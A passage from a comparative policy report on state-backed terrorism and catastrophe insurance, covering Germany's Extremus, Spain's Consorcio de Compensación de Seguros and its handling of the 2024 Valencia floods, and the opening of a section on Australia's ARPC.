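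Weak demand also helped shrink the guarantee. Extremus had bought enough reinsurance for a much larger business, and its premiums could not cover the cost. In March 2004 it therefore cut the upper private layer from €1.5 billion to €0.5 billion, and the government reduced its own share at the same time.

| € billion a year | 2003 | From March 2004 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private layers | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.53 |
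| Federal guarantee | 10.00 | 8.00 | 5.98 |
| Total | 13.00 | 10.00 | 8.51 |

The guarantee had fallen to €5.98 billion by 2022. The reason for this later cut is less clear, but Extremus may have needed less capacity because it had less business than in 2003. Private reinsurers took over about a quarter of the €2.02 billion reduction. The rest came from lowering the limit on what Extremus can pay, so customers now bear more of the risk of an extreme year.

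### Why companies did not buy

Price probably explains part of the shortfall. In the early tariff, full cover cost between €0.25 and €0.60 a year for each €1,000 insured. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell give an average of €0.10 for GAREAT in 2004, and cite a survey of American companies that found a median of about $0.06 per $1,000 for most of 2003. American insurers paid nothing in advance for federal reinsurance, which helped to keep their prices down. The comparison is rough, because the German figures are a few list prices and the others cover very different groups of customers. Low demand may also have contributed to the high prices, since Extremus had to recover the cost of its reinsurance from few companies.

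Many German companies also seem to have thought an attack on their property very unlikely. The Red Army Faction, a far-left group, carried out a series of attacks in the 1970s and 1980s, but major attacks have been fairly rare since then. In June 2025 a court in Darmstadt ruled that the landlord of a storage and office site could not charge its tenant for terrorism insurance, according to VersicherungsJournal's *Terrorversicherung* (2026). The premium was €1,100 a year, while the tenant's advance payments for running costs came to €312,000. The tenant argued that the site faced no particular danger, and the court agreed that the cover was not justified for an unimportant building in the countryside.

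Under the rule the court applied, landlords can pass the premium on to tenants only if the building or its surroundings have symbolic importance, house state authority or regularly attract crowds. Other landlords have to pay for the cover themselves, which gives them another reason not to buy it.

There is less evidence that companies were counting on state aid. A company that expects the government to compensate it after an attack has little reason to pay premiums, and the finance ministry did later consider replacing terrorism insurance with such compensation. But large companies, which might be the most likely to be rescued, paid most of the premiums. Banks also require insurance for some investments, and an expectation of state aid does not meet that requirement.

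Competition from other insurers also can't explain much of the early shortfall, because little other cover was available when Extremus opened. More has become available since. Liberty Specialty Markets, for example, began selling war and terrorism policies in Germany in 2018 to multinationals and to small and medium-sized German businesses. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Liberty had widened its definition of terrorism so that customers could claim without a ruling from the German state. Such rivals may have taken some business from Extremus, but its premium income grew while they were expanding.

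That growth began in 2017 and has taken premium income to its highest level in 20 years, though still below its 2003 level. The timing fits the perceived-risk explanation, since a lorry attack on a Berlin Christmas market had killed 12 people in December 2016. But in 2017 Extremus also began to offer cover for losses caused by damage at a supplier or customer, and for profits lost because of a terrorist threat. Companies may have bought cover because they were more worried or because the policy had become more useful, and the premium totals don't show which.

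### Renewals and the 2022 review

Until 2025 the government usually renewed its guarantee for only two or three years at a time. The first agreement ran to the end of 2005. That July, a week after the London bombings, the finance ministry extended it by two years and cited the attacks as proof that Germany needed the guarantee. Extremus then had 1,070 policyholders, according to Insurance Journal (2005).

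Later decisions came closer to the deadline. Alexander Mahnke, chairman of the GVNW, an association of corporate insurance buyers, complained in StrategicRISK that the government had renewed the guarantee very late in 2019. Companies had not known whether they could meet the insurance conditions attached to their investment financing. The next renewal was also late. Ladbury (2022), in *GVNW welcomes Extremus extension but calls for broader solution for systemic risks*, reported it on 10 November, about seven weeks before the guarantee was due to expire.

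Such a delay falls when many companies are negotiating their insurance for the following year. Without the guarantee, the private layers would have provided only €2.53 billion, less than a third of the total. A company could not easily buy replacement cover in advance, because it would have paid twice if the government then renewed the guarantee. The industry federation BDI said the 2022 decision had come late but still in time to secure the business.

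The guarantee now ran to the end of 2024, and the GDV urged the government and insurers to use the two years to develop a modern, long-term solution. The finance ministry had begun a review of the terrorism insurance market in 2022 with outside advisers. According to Stapf, it considered these options among others:

- **A state-owned reinsurer.** Ordinary insurers could then have included terrorism in their own policies and passed the risk on, as French and Australian insurers do. The state would have had to run the reinsurer and might have taken on losses that private companies now bear.
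- **Compulsory terrorism insurance.** Companies in safe places would have had to join, which would have spread the cost over many more customers. Owners like the Darmstadt landlord would have had to pay for a risk that they consider negligible.
- **State payments after an attack, in place of insurance.** Nobody would have paid premiums in quiet years. Taxpayers would have borne losses that private reinsurers now cover, and companies would have had no contract to show a lender.

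The ministry concluded that the existing structure was the most effective and gave Extremus a five-year guarantee from 1 January 2025. Stapf, whose company benefited from the decision, told WTW the ministry's conclusion but not its reasoning. Part of the appeal was probably that Extremus already existed and had cost the federal government nothing in claims.

Five years is a clear improvement for buyers, though many commercial property loans last longer. The ministry changed less than the GVNW had asked for. Mahnke wanted companies to be able to add cover for sites abroad and for other systemic risks, which could hit much of the economy at once. In 2026 Extremus still insured only sites in Germany and was not considering any extensions, although Stapf suggested it could one day take on risks such as pandemics or cyberattacks.

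### The higher entry threshold

Extremus originally accepted any company with a sum insured of at least €25 million. On 1 January 2026 it raised the minimum for new business to €50 million. Companies between the two amounts must now seek terrorism cover from ordinary insurers, as smaller companies already did.

The change probably costs Extremus little, because in its early years contracts with less than €100 million of terrorism cover made up more than 85% of its contracts but brought in only 17% of its premium. The change also keeps state support away from risks that private insurers are willing to carry. But German insurers don't have to offer terrorism cover, and a company with a €40 million factory can no longer go to Extremus if ordinary insurers turn it down. In France, the same company would have cover by law.

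### Dortmund, Berlin and the claims record

Extremus has paid very little in claims. Its first payment followed an attack on the football club Borussia Dortmund on 11 April 2017. Three bombs exploded beside the team's bus as it left a hotel for a Champions League match against Monaco, injuring a player and the driver. The organisers feared more bombs in the stadium and postponed the match by a day.

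Extremus had insured the stadium, but not the bus or the players, against losses from a terrorist threat. It paid for ticket refunds, catering, staff and public transport. Investigators later found that the attacker had bought options that would gain value if the club's share price fell. Because his motive was money, the bombing was not terrorism as the policy defined it. Stapf says the claim was still valid because of what the organisers knew when they postponed the match. If cover for a threat depended on the attacker's true motive, customers would have to wait for the police inquiry to learn whether they were insured.

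WTW gives the payment as €680,000 in its interview with Stapf but as $680,000 in its table on Germany. The euro figure is almost certainly right. At the average exchange rate for 2025, which WTW asked schemes to use, €680,000 is about $770,000, more than the $700,000 the table gives for all claims since 2002. The table makes sense if its amounts are in euros but mislabelled as dollars. In that case, Extremus has paid about €700,000 in total, including a small claim for a threat at a shopping centre, also in 2017. That total is less than 1% of its premium for 2003.

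Extremus also received claim notices after the Christmas market attack and after sabotage of Berlin's electricity supply, but paid nothing because the losses were smaller than the customers' retentions. Arsonists attacked the city's power infrastructure in September 2025 and January 2026, each time cutting electricity to households and businesses for several days. Three days into the January power cut, Extremus had received one claim notice, according to Gröger (2026), in *Berliner Stromausfall beschäftigt Extremus*.

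Stapf says left-wing extremists have been attacking energy and transport infrastructure more often, and he does not know whether this will continue. Such attacks can close businesses across a city without damaging their buildings. Extremus insures against the failure of an outside power supply, but only up to a much lower limit than for damage to a customer's own property. A longer power cut could therefore leave companies with large losses even in a year when most of Extremus's €8.51 billion went unspent.

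## Spain: what the Consorcio covers and how it charges

A Spanish company that insures its buildings must also pay for terrorism cover, which is optional for German companies. It pays a surcharge on its ordinary policy to the Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, which compensates it for damage from terrorism, floods, earthquakes and several other events. The private insurer collects the surcharge but normally carries none of this risk.

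### A public insurer with its own assets

The Consorcio's statute, *Real Decreto Legislativo 7/2004, de 29 de octubre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2004), defines it as a public business body with its own legal personality and assets separate from the state's. The economy minister appoints its board, and the head of the ministry's insurance directorate chairs it. The Consorcio proposes the surcharge and the directorate approves it, so the same official leads both bodies.

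The Consorcio insures customers directly. It is neither a reinsurer nor a pool of insurers, according to teaching slides from UNED, Spain's distance-learning university. It also winds up failed insurers and insures vehicles that private companies refuse. Separate charges pay for some of this work. *Spain*, a Lloyd's notice to its underwriters, lists charges of 0.15% on premiums for most non-life policies and 1.5% on motor liability premiums.

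When the law of 1954 merged the post-war funds into the Consorcio, the cover was much vaguer than it is now. Until 1986 it included any extraordinary hazard that ordinary policies excluded, according to Soriano Clavero (2023) in *Legislative story to the extraordinary risk covers*. Hail and snow counted if the insurance directorate declared them exceptional. The early rules also covered only 40% or 60% of the assessed loss after a flood. New regulations in 1987 replaced the open-ended cover with a list of defined events, so that customers and insurers would know in advance who would pay.

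### The list of perils

The natural events on the list are earthquakes, tsunamis, extraordinary floods, volcanic eruptions, meteorites and "atypical cyclonic storms", which include tornadoes and gusts above 120 km/h. The Consorcio also covers violent damage from terrorism, rebellion, sedition, riot and popular tumult. It pays for damage that the armed forces or the police cause in peacetime too, for example to a shop during a raid.

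This mandate is broad but limited to a closed list of perils, and the Consorcio cannot pay for an event outside it, however severe. It covers landslides, rising groundwater and subsidence only if rain causes them at the same time as an extraordinary flood in the area. In early 2026, residents of Grazalema, a town in Andalusia, had to leave their homes because of a risk of collapse linked to underground water. elEconomista reported that the evacuation had reopened the debate over which geological risks the scheme should cover.

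The Consorcio covers wind damage in places where gusts passed 120 km/h, which the weather service maps. If a roof blows off just outside the mapped area, its owner depends on whatever storm cover the private policy includes. The regulations first set the threshold at 140 km/h, in 2004, and the government later lowered it.

Spain's criminal code defines terrorism by its aims, such as subverting the constitutional order or spreading terror among the population. Nobody has to declare an attack or a disaster before the Consorcio pays, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover* (2025). But the statute excludes events that the government classes as a "national catastrophe or calamity" because of their size and severity. Spanish customers can't know in advance which disasters the government might exclude, whereas Extremus customers can read its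 cap in euros before they buy. The government did not exclude the 2024 Valencia floods, the most expensive event in the Consorcio's history.

The statute also excludes armed conflict, even without a declaration of war. That could lead to disputes over sabotage linked to a foreign state, which Stapf described as hard to attribute. It is also unclear whether nuclear attacks are covered, because WTW lists nuclear terrorism as covered by the Consorcio, but the statute excludes losses resulting from nuclear energy. The standard policy clause, in BOE's *Resolución de 28 de marzo de 2018* (2018), makes an exception to this exclusion for direct damage to an insured nuclear plant when a listed event strikes the plant itself.

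The Consorcio covers business interruption only if the private policy includes it and the event has caused some physical damage. It excludes losses from a failure of outside power, gas or fuel supplies, even when a listed event caused the failure. A Spanish company that lost electricity as companies in Berlin did would therefore get nothing from the Consorcio for the power cut, whereas Extremus offers at least limited cover.

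### Two contracts in one policy

Private insurers must include the Consorcio's cover in most of the property, motor, rail, life, accident and business interruption policies they sell. Policies on goods in transit, ships, aircraft, farm production and building work do not include it, so a bridge has no cover from the Consorcio until it is finished. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes reports that the Consorcio covered 146.7 million policies at the end of 2024.

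Suppose a shopkeeper insures premises and stock for €500,000. The insurer must include in the policy an official clause that sets out what the Consorcio covers and how to claim. With this clause, the policy contains two contracts, one with the private insurer for ordinary risks such as fire and theft, and one with the Consorcio for extraordinary risks. The shopkeeper pays the insurer's premium plus a surcharge of €90. The insurer keeps 5% of the surcharge, or €4.50, as commission and sends the other €85.50 to the Consorcio in its monthly payment. If the insurer pays late, it loses the commission and owes interest.

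A riot then causes €40,000 of damage to the shop. The shopkeeper, or an insurer or broker acting for them, claims from the Consorcio by telephone or online. The Consorcio assesses the damage itself, is not bound by the insurer's valuation, and subtracts a 7% deductible. It pays the remaining €37,200 straight into the shopkeeper's bank account. Homes and cars have no deductible. For windstorms, private insurers handle the claims instead and the Consorcio reimburses them, according to UNED.

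The Consorcio insures the same property for the same sums as the private policy, so an owner who has insured a building for too little has the same shortfall after an earthquake as after a kitchen fire. Cars with only compulsory liability insurance are an exception. Their owners have no private cover for damage to the car, but since 2016 the Consorcio has paid its market value if a flood or another listed event destroys it. A seven-day waiting period, which applies only to natural events, stops people from getting cover for a flood that is already on its way.

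Insurers carry much less risk under this arrangement than in France. A French insurer is liable for its customers' terrorism claims and recovers the money through GAREAT. A Spanish insurer that leaves terrorism to the Consorcio is never liable for those claims, so it needs no reinsurance for them. When reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, Spanish insurers could sell property policies as before.

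As in Germany, customers may have to establish the cause of a loss before they know which contract applies. This is less of a problem in Spain because everyone with a property policy has both contracts, for the same sums, so the cause usually determines only which insurer pays.

### Why private insurers stay out

Private insurers may cover the listed perils themselves. The Consorcio had a monopoly until a 1990 law ended it, as European Economic Community rules required after Spain joined. Every policy must now state that customers are free to insure extraordinary risks with a private company.

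Hardly anyone buys private cover for these risks, because the law attaches the surcharge to the type of policy, whether or not the Consorcio carries the risk. If the shopkeeper's insurer agreed to cover riots and floods, the shopkeeper would still owe the €90 surcharge on top of the insurer's own charge for that cover. In return for the surcharge, the Consorcio would pay only if the private insurer became insolvent. That guarantee has some value, but few customers would pay twice to get it. WTW reports that in practice the private market doesn't offer this cover.

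Charging everyone prevents adverse selection. If customers could avoid the surcharge by insuring privately, private companies would take the buildings on high ground and leave the Consorcio with the riverside houses. But the rule also preserves most of the economic effect of the Consorcio's former legal monopoly, because no competitor tests whether the surcharge is too high.

Foreign insurers must also collect the surcharge. Lloyd's issued its notice after the Consorcio authorities audited its payments. The surcharge counts as public revenue, so the state can recover unpaid amounts with much the same powers it uses for taxes.

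### What customers pay

Until 1986 the surcharge was a percentage of the private premium, at various times between 0.25% and 15%. Since 1987 it has been a percentage of the sum insured for most property. Soriano Clavero explains that after the change, the Consorcio's income no longer depended on insurers' pricing decisions. The change also means the surcharge does not rise with a building's fire risk, unlike GAREAT's charge. The current rates are in BOE's *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2025* (2025).

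| Type of property | Surcharge per year for each €1,000 insured (€) | Rate on any amount above €600 million (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes and blocks of flats | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Offices | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Shops, factories and other business property | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Roads, railways, runways and pipelines | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Dams | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Bridges | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Tunnels and mines | 1.25 | 1.25 |
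| Marinas | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The Consorcio charges €2.10 a year to cover a car, whatever its value. The 2025 resolution left the property rates unchanged but added a €0.30 charge for light personal vehicles such as electric scooters. This charge applies once their owners have to buy liability insurance.

For a home with the building insured for €200,000 and the contents for €50,000, the surcharge is

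€250,000 × 0.07 / 1,000 = €17.50 a year.

If the policy also pays for somewhere to live during repairs, the rate rises to 0.0735 and the surcharge to €18.38.

The owner of a factory insured for €70 million pays a surcharge of €12,600, at a rate of 0.18 per thousand. Insuring €10 million of income for one year of interruption adds €1,800 at the same rate. The insurer keeps €720 of the €14,400 total and passes on €13,680. For the French factory in AMRAE's example, which had the same sum insured, the insurer owed GAREAT €18,000 before any refund for terrorism alone, whereas the Spanish surcharge also pays for floods and earthquakes. The Consorcio can charge less partly because almost every insured property in the country contributes and partly because it does not buy reinsurance.

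A Spanish owner can reduce the surcharge by accepting a limit below the full value of the property, but the limit then applies to the whole policy, including ordinary fires. The surcharge is the larger of two amounts:

max(limit × *c* × rate, total value × *p* × rate).

The coefficient *c* and the percentage *p* depend on how much of the value the limit covers. For a limit of €20 million on the €70 million factory, *c* is 1.7 and *p* is 65%. The two amounts are €6,120 and €8,190, and the owner pays the larger. Giving up 71% of the cover therefore saves 35% of the surcharge. In France the same reduction, for terrorism only, saved about 18%.

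### The 2018 revision

The current property rates date from July 2018, when the insurance directorate cut the rate for homes from 0.08 to 0.07 and the rate for factories from 0.21 to 0.18. The directorate wanted to slow the rapid growth of the reserve, the money the Consorcio keeps for bad years.

Soriano Clavero reports in *The new rate for extraordinary risks* that between 1987 and 2016 the Consorcio collected €13,367 million in surcharges for property damage and paid €8,437 million in claims, both in 2016 prices. She calls the ratio of claims to surcharges, 63%, the average combined ratio, but insurers usually call this a loss ratio. A combined ratio normally includes expenses as well, which would make the figure higher. An insurer whose combined ratio is above 100% loses money before investment income.

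Annual claims also varied widely around the average. They were 27% of surcharges in 1993 but 308% in 1987, and they exceeded surcharges in five of the 30 years.

To set a new rate, the Consorcio first divided average yearly claims by the average sum insured, separately for each type of property. For all property together this comes to about 8.6 cents per €1,000 insured, against an average surcharge of 13.7 cents. It then added a margin for years much worse than average, and finally an allowance for expenses:

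rate = claims cost × (1 + margin) / (1 − expenses as a share of the rate).

The margin matters most, because 30 years of claims reveal very little about large earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. The article does not give the margin's size, so readers can't check whether the cuts follow from the data. A low ratio may mean that customers paid too much, but it may also mean that Spain was lucky. The Valencia floods of 2024 cost nearly €5 billion, roughly half as much as all the property claims of those 30 years.

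The Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros cut some, but not all, of the prices that the method covered. It cut rates for life, accident and business interruption by more than those for property, and expected to lose 13% of its total surcharge income, or €95 million based on 2017 figures. After 18 months, it found that surcharges had fallen by 14% after adjusting for growth in the sums insured, close to its forecast.

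The same data show that some customers subsidise others. Claims came to 51% of surcharges for homes and 32% for vehicles, but 117% for offices, 139% for shops and other small businesses, and 329% for roads, bridges and other civil works. But the Consorcio did not change the rates for offices and civil works, because these groups are too small for their results to be reliable. It merged shops with factories, where claims had been 60% of surcharges. This simplified the tariff, since insurers had found it hard to tell the two apart, but it also means that factories pay part of the cost of insuring shops.

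### Should everyone pay the same rate?

The rate for each type of property is the same throughout Spain. Soriano Clavero describes this as compensation between regions, alongside compensation between perils and between years. The debate is mainly about natural disasters, because terrorism accounts for only 3.3% of what the Consorcio has paid since 1971.

For example, two homes might each be insured for €250,000. One is on a hill and never floods. The other is by a river and floods every 50 years on average, with €50,000 of damage each time. Its expected flood damage is €1,000 a year, but both owners pay a surcharge of €17.50. The surcharges from about 57 homes on the hill are needed to cover the expected damage to the one by the river.

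Supporters of the flat rate can point out that the owner on the hill, even with no risk at all, would save only €17.50 a year if Spain charged by location. The owner by the river would face a bill of €1,000 and might cancel the whole policy, losing fire cover as well. Many people in exposed places are not rich and bought their homes long ago. After a flood, the government would be under pressure to help those without insurance, so taxpayers might bear the loss anyway.

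The flat rate also helps to keep cover almost universal among people who have insurance, but Spanish owners don't have to insure a home unless it has a mortgage. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes puts take-up at about 80% of homes, which leaves roughly one in five without protection from the Consorcio. Schernberg gives a higher figure of 90 to 95% for the French and Spanish schemes.

The strongest argument against the flat rate is that it weakens the financial incentive to prevent damage. Suppose the owner by the river could halve the damage with flood barriers that cost €4,000. The barriers would reduce expected claims by €500 a year and pay for themselves in eight years. But the Consorcio would keep the whole saving, because the surcharge would stay the same and homes have no deductible. The owner would still have other reasons to install them, such as safety and avoiding the misery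 of a flooded house, but no financial one. A business with the same risk would save only €35 a year, through its 7% deductible.

The surcharge also does not discourage people from building or buying on a flood plain. Schernberg's evidence on Flood Re in Britain suggests that cheap insurance can affect the price of homes at risk of flooding. Spain's scheme is much older and covers everyone, so its effect may differ.

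A small discount for safer buildings would achieve little, since even 20% off the surcharge on the riverside home would save its owner only €3.50 a year. To make prevention financially worthwhile, the Consorcio would have to charge exposed owners much closer to their expected losses, which would undo the solidarity of the flat rate. Building rules and limits on construction near rivers could reduce damage without raising anyone's surcharge, though they do more for new homes than for existing ones. The Consorcio also has a legal duty to plan and promote prevention.

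The Consorcio could charge by location. Until 1997 policyholders paid an extra charge for flood risk on buildings close to a river, an inlet or the sea. Insurers now have to report each property's location when they pass on the surcharge, so the Consorcio has much of the information it would need. Customers could not avoid a higher charge by buying extraordinary-risk cover elsewhere, although some might stop insuring their homes.

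For terrorism there is less to gain from varying the price, because attacks are so hard to forecast. The Consorcio's customers pay one surcharge for all the perils on the list, so it would have to split the surcharge in two to vary the rate for floods while keeping a flat rate for terrorism.

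## Spain: the Consorcio's reserve and the 2024 Valencia floods

The Consorcio pays claims from surcharges it has saved over decades. In October 2024, floods around Valencia cost it nearly €5 billion, far more than GAREAT and Extremus have paid in their entire history. It met the cost without raising the surcharge or asking the state for money.

### How the reserve grows and shrinks

In a quiet year the Consorcio takes in more than it spends and puts the difference into an equalisation reserve. In a bad year it draws the reserve down:

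reserve at year end = reserve at start + surcharges + investment income − claims − running costs − tax.

GAREAT, by contrast, returns unspent premium to its members, and Extremus spends part of its premium on reinsurance. The Consorcio's surcharges bring in roughly €640 million a year, judging by its forecast for the 2018 rate cut. That estimate is based on 2017 levels of insurance, so today's income is probably higher.

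The Consorcio's statute, published by BOE, requires a single reserve for all its work except farm insurance. The Consorcio can therefore use the same money to pay claims from a flood, a bombing or a crash caused by an uninsured driver. Its contributions to the reserve are tax-deductible up to a limit.

The reserve held about €7.1 billion in October 2025, a year after the floods, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes. If that figure already allowed for unpaid flood claims, the floods used roughly 41% of the approximately €12.1 billion the reserve would otherwise have held. The reserve probably fell by less than the floods cost, because surcharges and investment income kept coming in.

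### Why the Consorcio buys no reinsurance

The statute allows the Consorcio to buy reinsurance, but a year after the floods the Consorcio still considered its reserve large enough without it. The World Forum says the Consorcio judges this mainly by Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules, which broadly require insurers to be able to survive a loss expected once in 200 years.

Saving is also likely to be cheaper than buying cover in the long run. GAREAT pays investors 5.25% a year for cover from its catastrophe bond, more than five times the expected loss. At that price, €1 billion of cover would cost the Consorcio €52.5 million a year, or about 8% of its surcharge income. Flood cover may be priced differently, but reinsurers have to charge more than they expect to pay out. A public body that can hold its savings for decades until a bad year can keep that margin.

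But without reinsurance, no foreign capital helps pay for a Spanish disaster. A second flood as costly as Valencia's would cut the reserve from €7.1 billion to about €2.1 billion, and a third soon afterwards would exhaust it.

### The guarantee behind the reserve

The state would then have to help, because the statute gives the Consorcio's financial obligations the same state guarantee as the Treasury's own. The statute sets no cap on this guarantee, no fee for it and no level of loss at which it begins. In France and Germany, by contrast, the state's share starts above an agreed threshold.

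The guarantee appears among the rules on the Consorcio's borrowing, which suggests that in a shortfall the Consorcio could borrow to pay claims, and that lenders would accept its debt because the state guaranteed it. But the annual budget law limits how much it can borrow, so a very large loss would probably also need a political decision. The state can also subsidise the Consorcio directly when surcharges are too low for the risks it covers.

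Spain has never had to use the guarantee. Other public schemes have come under more strain. Schernberg notes that recent droughts reduced the capital of France's CCR, and that New Zealand's scheme needed Treasury support after major earthquakes. She advises governments to avoid open-ended guarantees.

Spain's guarantee is open-ended, but the government can avoid paying under it by declaring an event a national catastrophe, which the Consorcio does not cover. Such a declaration would protect taxpayers but leave policyholders without cover when they most needed it. The government would also find it hard to explain to the victims of another flood, because it let the Consorcio pay claims from the Valencia floods.

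### What the floods cost

The floods of 29 October 2024 and the following days killed 238 people, 230 of them in the Valencia region. *Comparativa de la DANA de Valencia de octubre de 2024* (Soriano Clavero, 2025) reports 209,470 valid claims costing €4,964 million in end-2024 prices. The Consorcio's ten other most significant floods since 1971 together cost €3,184 million. The previous record was €1,005 million, for the 1983 floods in the Basque Country.

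| Type of claim | Valid claims | Cost (€ million) | Average (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 132,357 | 1,200 | 9,069 |
| Homes and blocks of flats | 59,252 | 1,069 | 18,045 |
| Shops and other commercial premises | 12,623 | 1,322 | 104,692 |
| Industry | 4,197 | 1,257 | 299,391 |
| Other | 1,041 | 117 | 112,000 |

Shops and industry made 8% of the claims but accounted for 52% of the cost. The vehicle total would have been lower before 2016, when cars with only liability insurance had no cover.

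The Consorcio's initial estimate of the cost was €3.5 billion, according to El Periòdic Valencià's *El Consorci de Compensació d'Assegurances ha abonat més de 216 milions d'euros*. A year later, *The 2024 Valencia Floods*, by its director of operations, Villamayor Pozo (2025), gave an expected final cost of about €4.8 billion. In October 2026, Antena 3's *La DANA de 2024, la catástrofe natural más costosa en España* put the Consorcio's compensation at more than €5.1 billion. The first estimate was more than €1 billion too low, which might have mattered to a scheme with a tight annual limit, but the Consorcio had plenty in reserve.

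The losses, which the Consorcio covered in place of the insurers, were also concentrated among the customers of a few companies. Soriano Clavero found that six companies or groups had sold the policies behind 55% of the cost, with losses of €300 million to €687 million each.

### How quickly it paid

The Consorcio had 292 staff and received more than 250,000 claims, about as many as it usually handles in ten years. In *The Floods Caused by the Cut-off Low in October–November 2024*, its director general, Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca (2025), called the floods "a management challenge rather than a financial one". The Consorcio hired 113 temporary workers and relied on 38 private insurers, which carried none of the risk, to assess 116,000 of the claims. According to Villamayor Pozo, nearly 2,300 extra loss adjusters worked on the floods, most of them from private insurers and specialist firms.

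The Consorcio had dealt with half of the claims by mid-January 2025, eleven weeks after the floods, 90% by mid-April, and 98% after a year. These percentages include refusals, and a claim for a small car counts the same as one for a large factory. Payment was slower. By March 2025 the Consorcio had paid €2.6 billion, a little over half of the total in Soriano Clavero's count. In autumn 2025 about 20% of the money was still unpaid. It related to only 4% of the claims, mostly from large businesses, whose losses take longer to value.

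By 27 March 2026 the Consorcio had paid €4,379 million on 212,237 claims and refused 36,903 as duplicates or because the policy did not cover the loss. Europa Press reported these figures from a government reply to parliament in *El Consorcio paga el 85,2% de indemnizaciones por daños en bienes* (2026). Claimants had lodged 5,083 complaints, about 2% of the number of claims.

Nearly all the evidence that the Consorcio performed well comes from the Consorcio itself or the government. According to Antena 3, the victims' group Daños Valencia said two years after the floods that some people were still struggling to get compensation, including owners of cars that had been swept away and had not been found.

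The Consorcio sped up payment partly by relaxing its rules. It accepted photographs as proof that a car was beyond repair, and added 20% to the market value of cars that had only liability insurance. The Consorcio says it waived the 7% deductible for shops and industrial firms with annual turnover below €6 million. It also dropped the usual reduction in payouts for underinsured property when the damage was below €10,000 or the shortfall in cover was moderate.

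Soriano Clavero says that lower deductibles and more generous car valuations raised the average claim, although she thinks greater vulnerability to the floods mattered more. Private reinsurers might have refused to share the cost of payments beyond the original terms. The Consorcio could decide for itself whether to make them because it was spending its own reserve.

### How long the reserve will take to recover

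The Consorcio did not raise its surcharges for 2025 or 2026. The table gives three rough estimates of how long replacing the €4,964 million would take at current rates.

| What the Consorcio adds to the reserve | € million a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| All surcharges, with no claims at all | 640 | 8 |
| The 37% of surcharges left after average claims | 237 | 21 |
| The same 37%, plus a 3% return on €7.1 billion | 450 | 11 |

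The 37% comes from property claims between 1987 and 2016, when rates were higher, so today's rates may leave less. Running costs and tax would also lengthen the recovery, while growth in the value of insured property and returns on the money added each year would shorten it. A recovery time of one to two decades is therefore plausible if no other very large disaster happens in the meantime.

The 2018 rate cut made little difference to the outcome. It reduced income by about €95 million a year, or roughly €600 million by the time of the floods, equal to 12% of their cost.

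### Terrorism claims and the need for a policy

Terrorism accounts for 3.3% of the Consorcio's payments since 1971, a share that would be higher without the cost of the Valencia floods. Over that period Spain suffered decades of attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA, including a bomb on 30 December 2006 that killed two people and wrecked a car park at Madrid's airport. It also suffered the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004, which killed more than 190 people on four commuter trains.

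After attacks like these, the Consorcio pays only people and companies that had a suitable policy and had paid the surcharge. It covers deaths and injuries through life and accident insurance, and damage to trains through railway insurance. A railway that doesn't insure its trains pays no surcharge and has no claim if someone bombs them. In 2006, drivers with only liability insurance likewise paid no surcharge and had no claim for cars damaged in the airport car park bombing.

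Some of the flood victims in Valencia had no insurance. Villamayor Pozo reports that fewer people were insured in rural areas, where recovery has been slower and has depended more on direct aid. By August 2026 the state had paid €155 million in grants and advances for damage to homes and their contents, and €348 million to businesses and the self-employed, according to La Moncloa (2026), the prime minister's office. Some of this money may have gone to people who also had insurance.

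### One reserve for floods and bombs

The Consorcio's single reserve can be smaller than the total of separate reserves for each type of disaster. Suppose that a flood and a terrorist attack each have an independent 1% chance of causing a €5 billion loss in any year. Two separate funds would need €10 billion in total. A shared fund of €5 billion could pay for either disaster, and the chance of both happening in the same year would be one in 10,000.

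After a first loss, the other disaster could happen before the shared fund is full again. The chance of this is about 10% if the fund takes 11 years to recover and 19% if it takes 21. If an attack had happened in late 2025, the Consorcio's reserve would have held €7.1 billion instead of about €12.1 billion. That would still have covered any terrorist attack Spain has suffered many times over, but perhaps not a much worse one.

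Floods also give the Consorcio practice in handling claims every year, and assessing flood damage to a shop is much the same as assessing bomb damage. Extremus has paid only two claims since 2002, so nobody knows how it would cope with thousands. Frequent floods probably also make the surcharge easier to defend, since customers can see what it pays for. A fund for terrorism alone might go decades without a large claim, and politicians could be tempted to spend it or abolish the charge.

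Pooling makes it hard to tell whether each peril brings in enough to cover its own claims. If the Consorcio divided the €17.50 surcharge on a typical home in proportion to past claims, terrorism's share would be about 58 cents. That may be far too little to cover the risk of an attack worse than any on record. A newly added peril, such as accidents caused by AI, could also draw on the reserve before its own surcharges had contributed much.

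Floods are much more likely than terrorism to drain the reserve. The Valencia region was affected in seven of the ten earlier floods that Soriano Clavero compares. Another storm hit the province in October 2026, and the Consorcio received 6,528 claims from across Spain within days, according to Europa Press' *El Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros recibe más de 6.500 solicitudes* (2026). That is a small fraction of the 2024 number, but the money will come from the same reserve.

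## Australia: the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation

Australian insurers can exclude terrorism from commercial property policies, but the *Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003* overrides the exclusion once a minister declares that a terrorist attack has happened. The insurer then owes the claim. The Act also established the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a state-owned reinsurer that sells insurers cover for these claims. In 2022 ARPC took on a second pool, for cyclones, which has very different rules.

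### How a declaration overrides an exclusion

The minister must make a declaration if satisfied that a terrorist act, as defined in the Criminal Code, has happened in Australia. The minister must first consult the minister responsible for ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. An act of war does not count, and a threat counts only if it caused someone an economic loss. The minister cannot revoke a declaration.

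Suppose a bomb damages a shopping centre whose policy excludes terrorism. The insurer can refuse the claim before a declaration, but afterwards it must pay for repairs and, if the policy covers business interruption, for lost rent. The policy's usual limits and deductibles still apply. A café behind the police cordon can also claim if its policy covers income lost when the owner can't use the premises.

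The override also applies to an owner's or occupier's liability. If injured shoppers sue the centre over poor security, its liability insurer cannot rely on a terrorism exclusion either.

An insurer cannot avoid the override by excluding chemical or biological contamination instead of terrorism. But the scheme does not cover nuclear or radiological losses, cyberattacks, government property or workers' compensation. It also excludes ordinary home, car and life insurance, and product and professional liability, according to Mondaq's *Insurance cover for terrorism related losses*. The scheme now covers high-value residential buildings.

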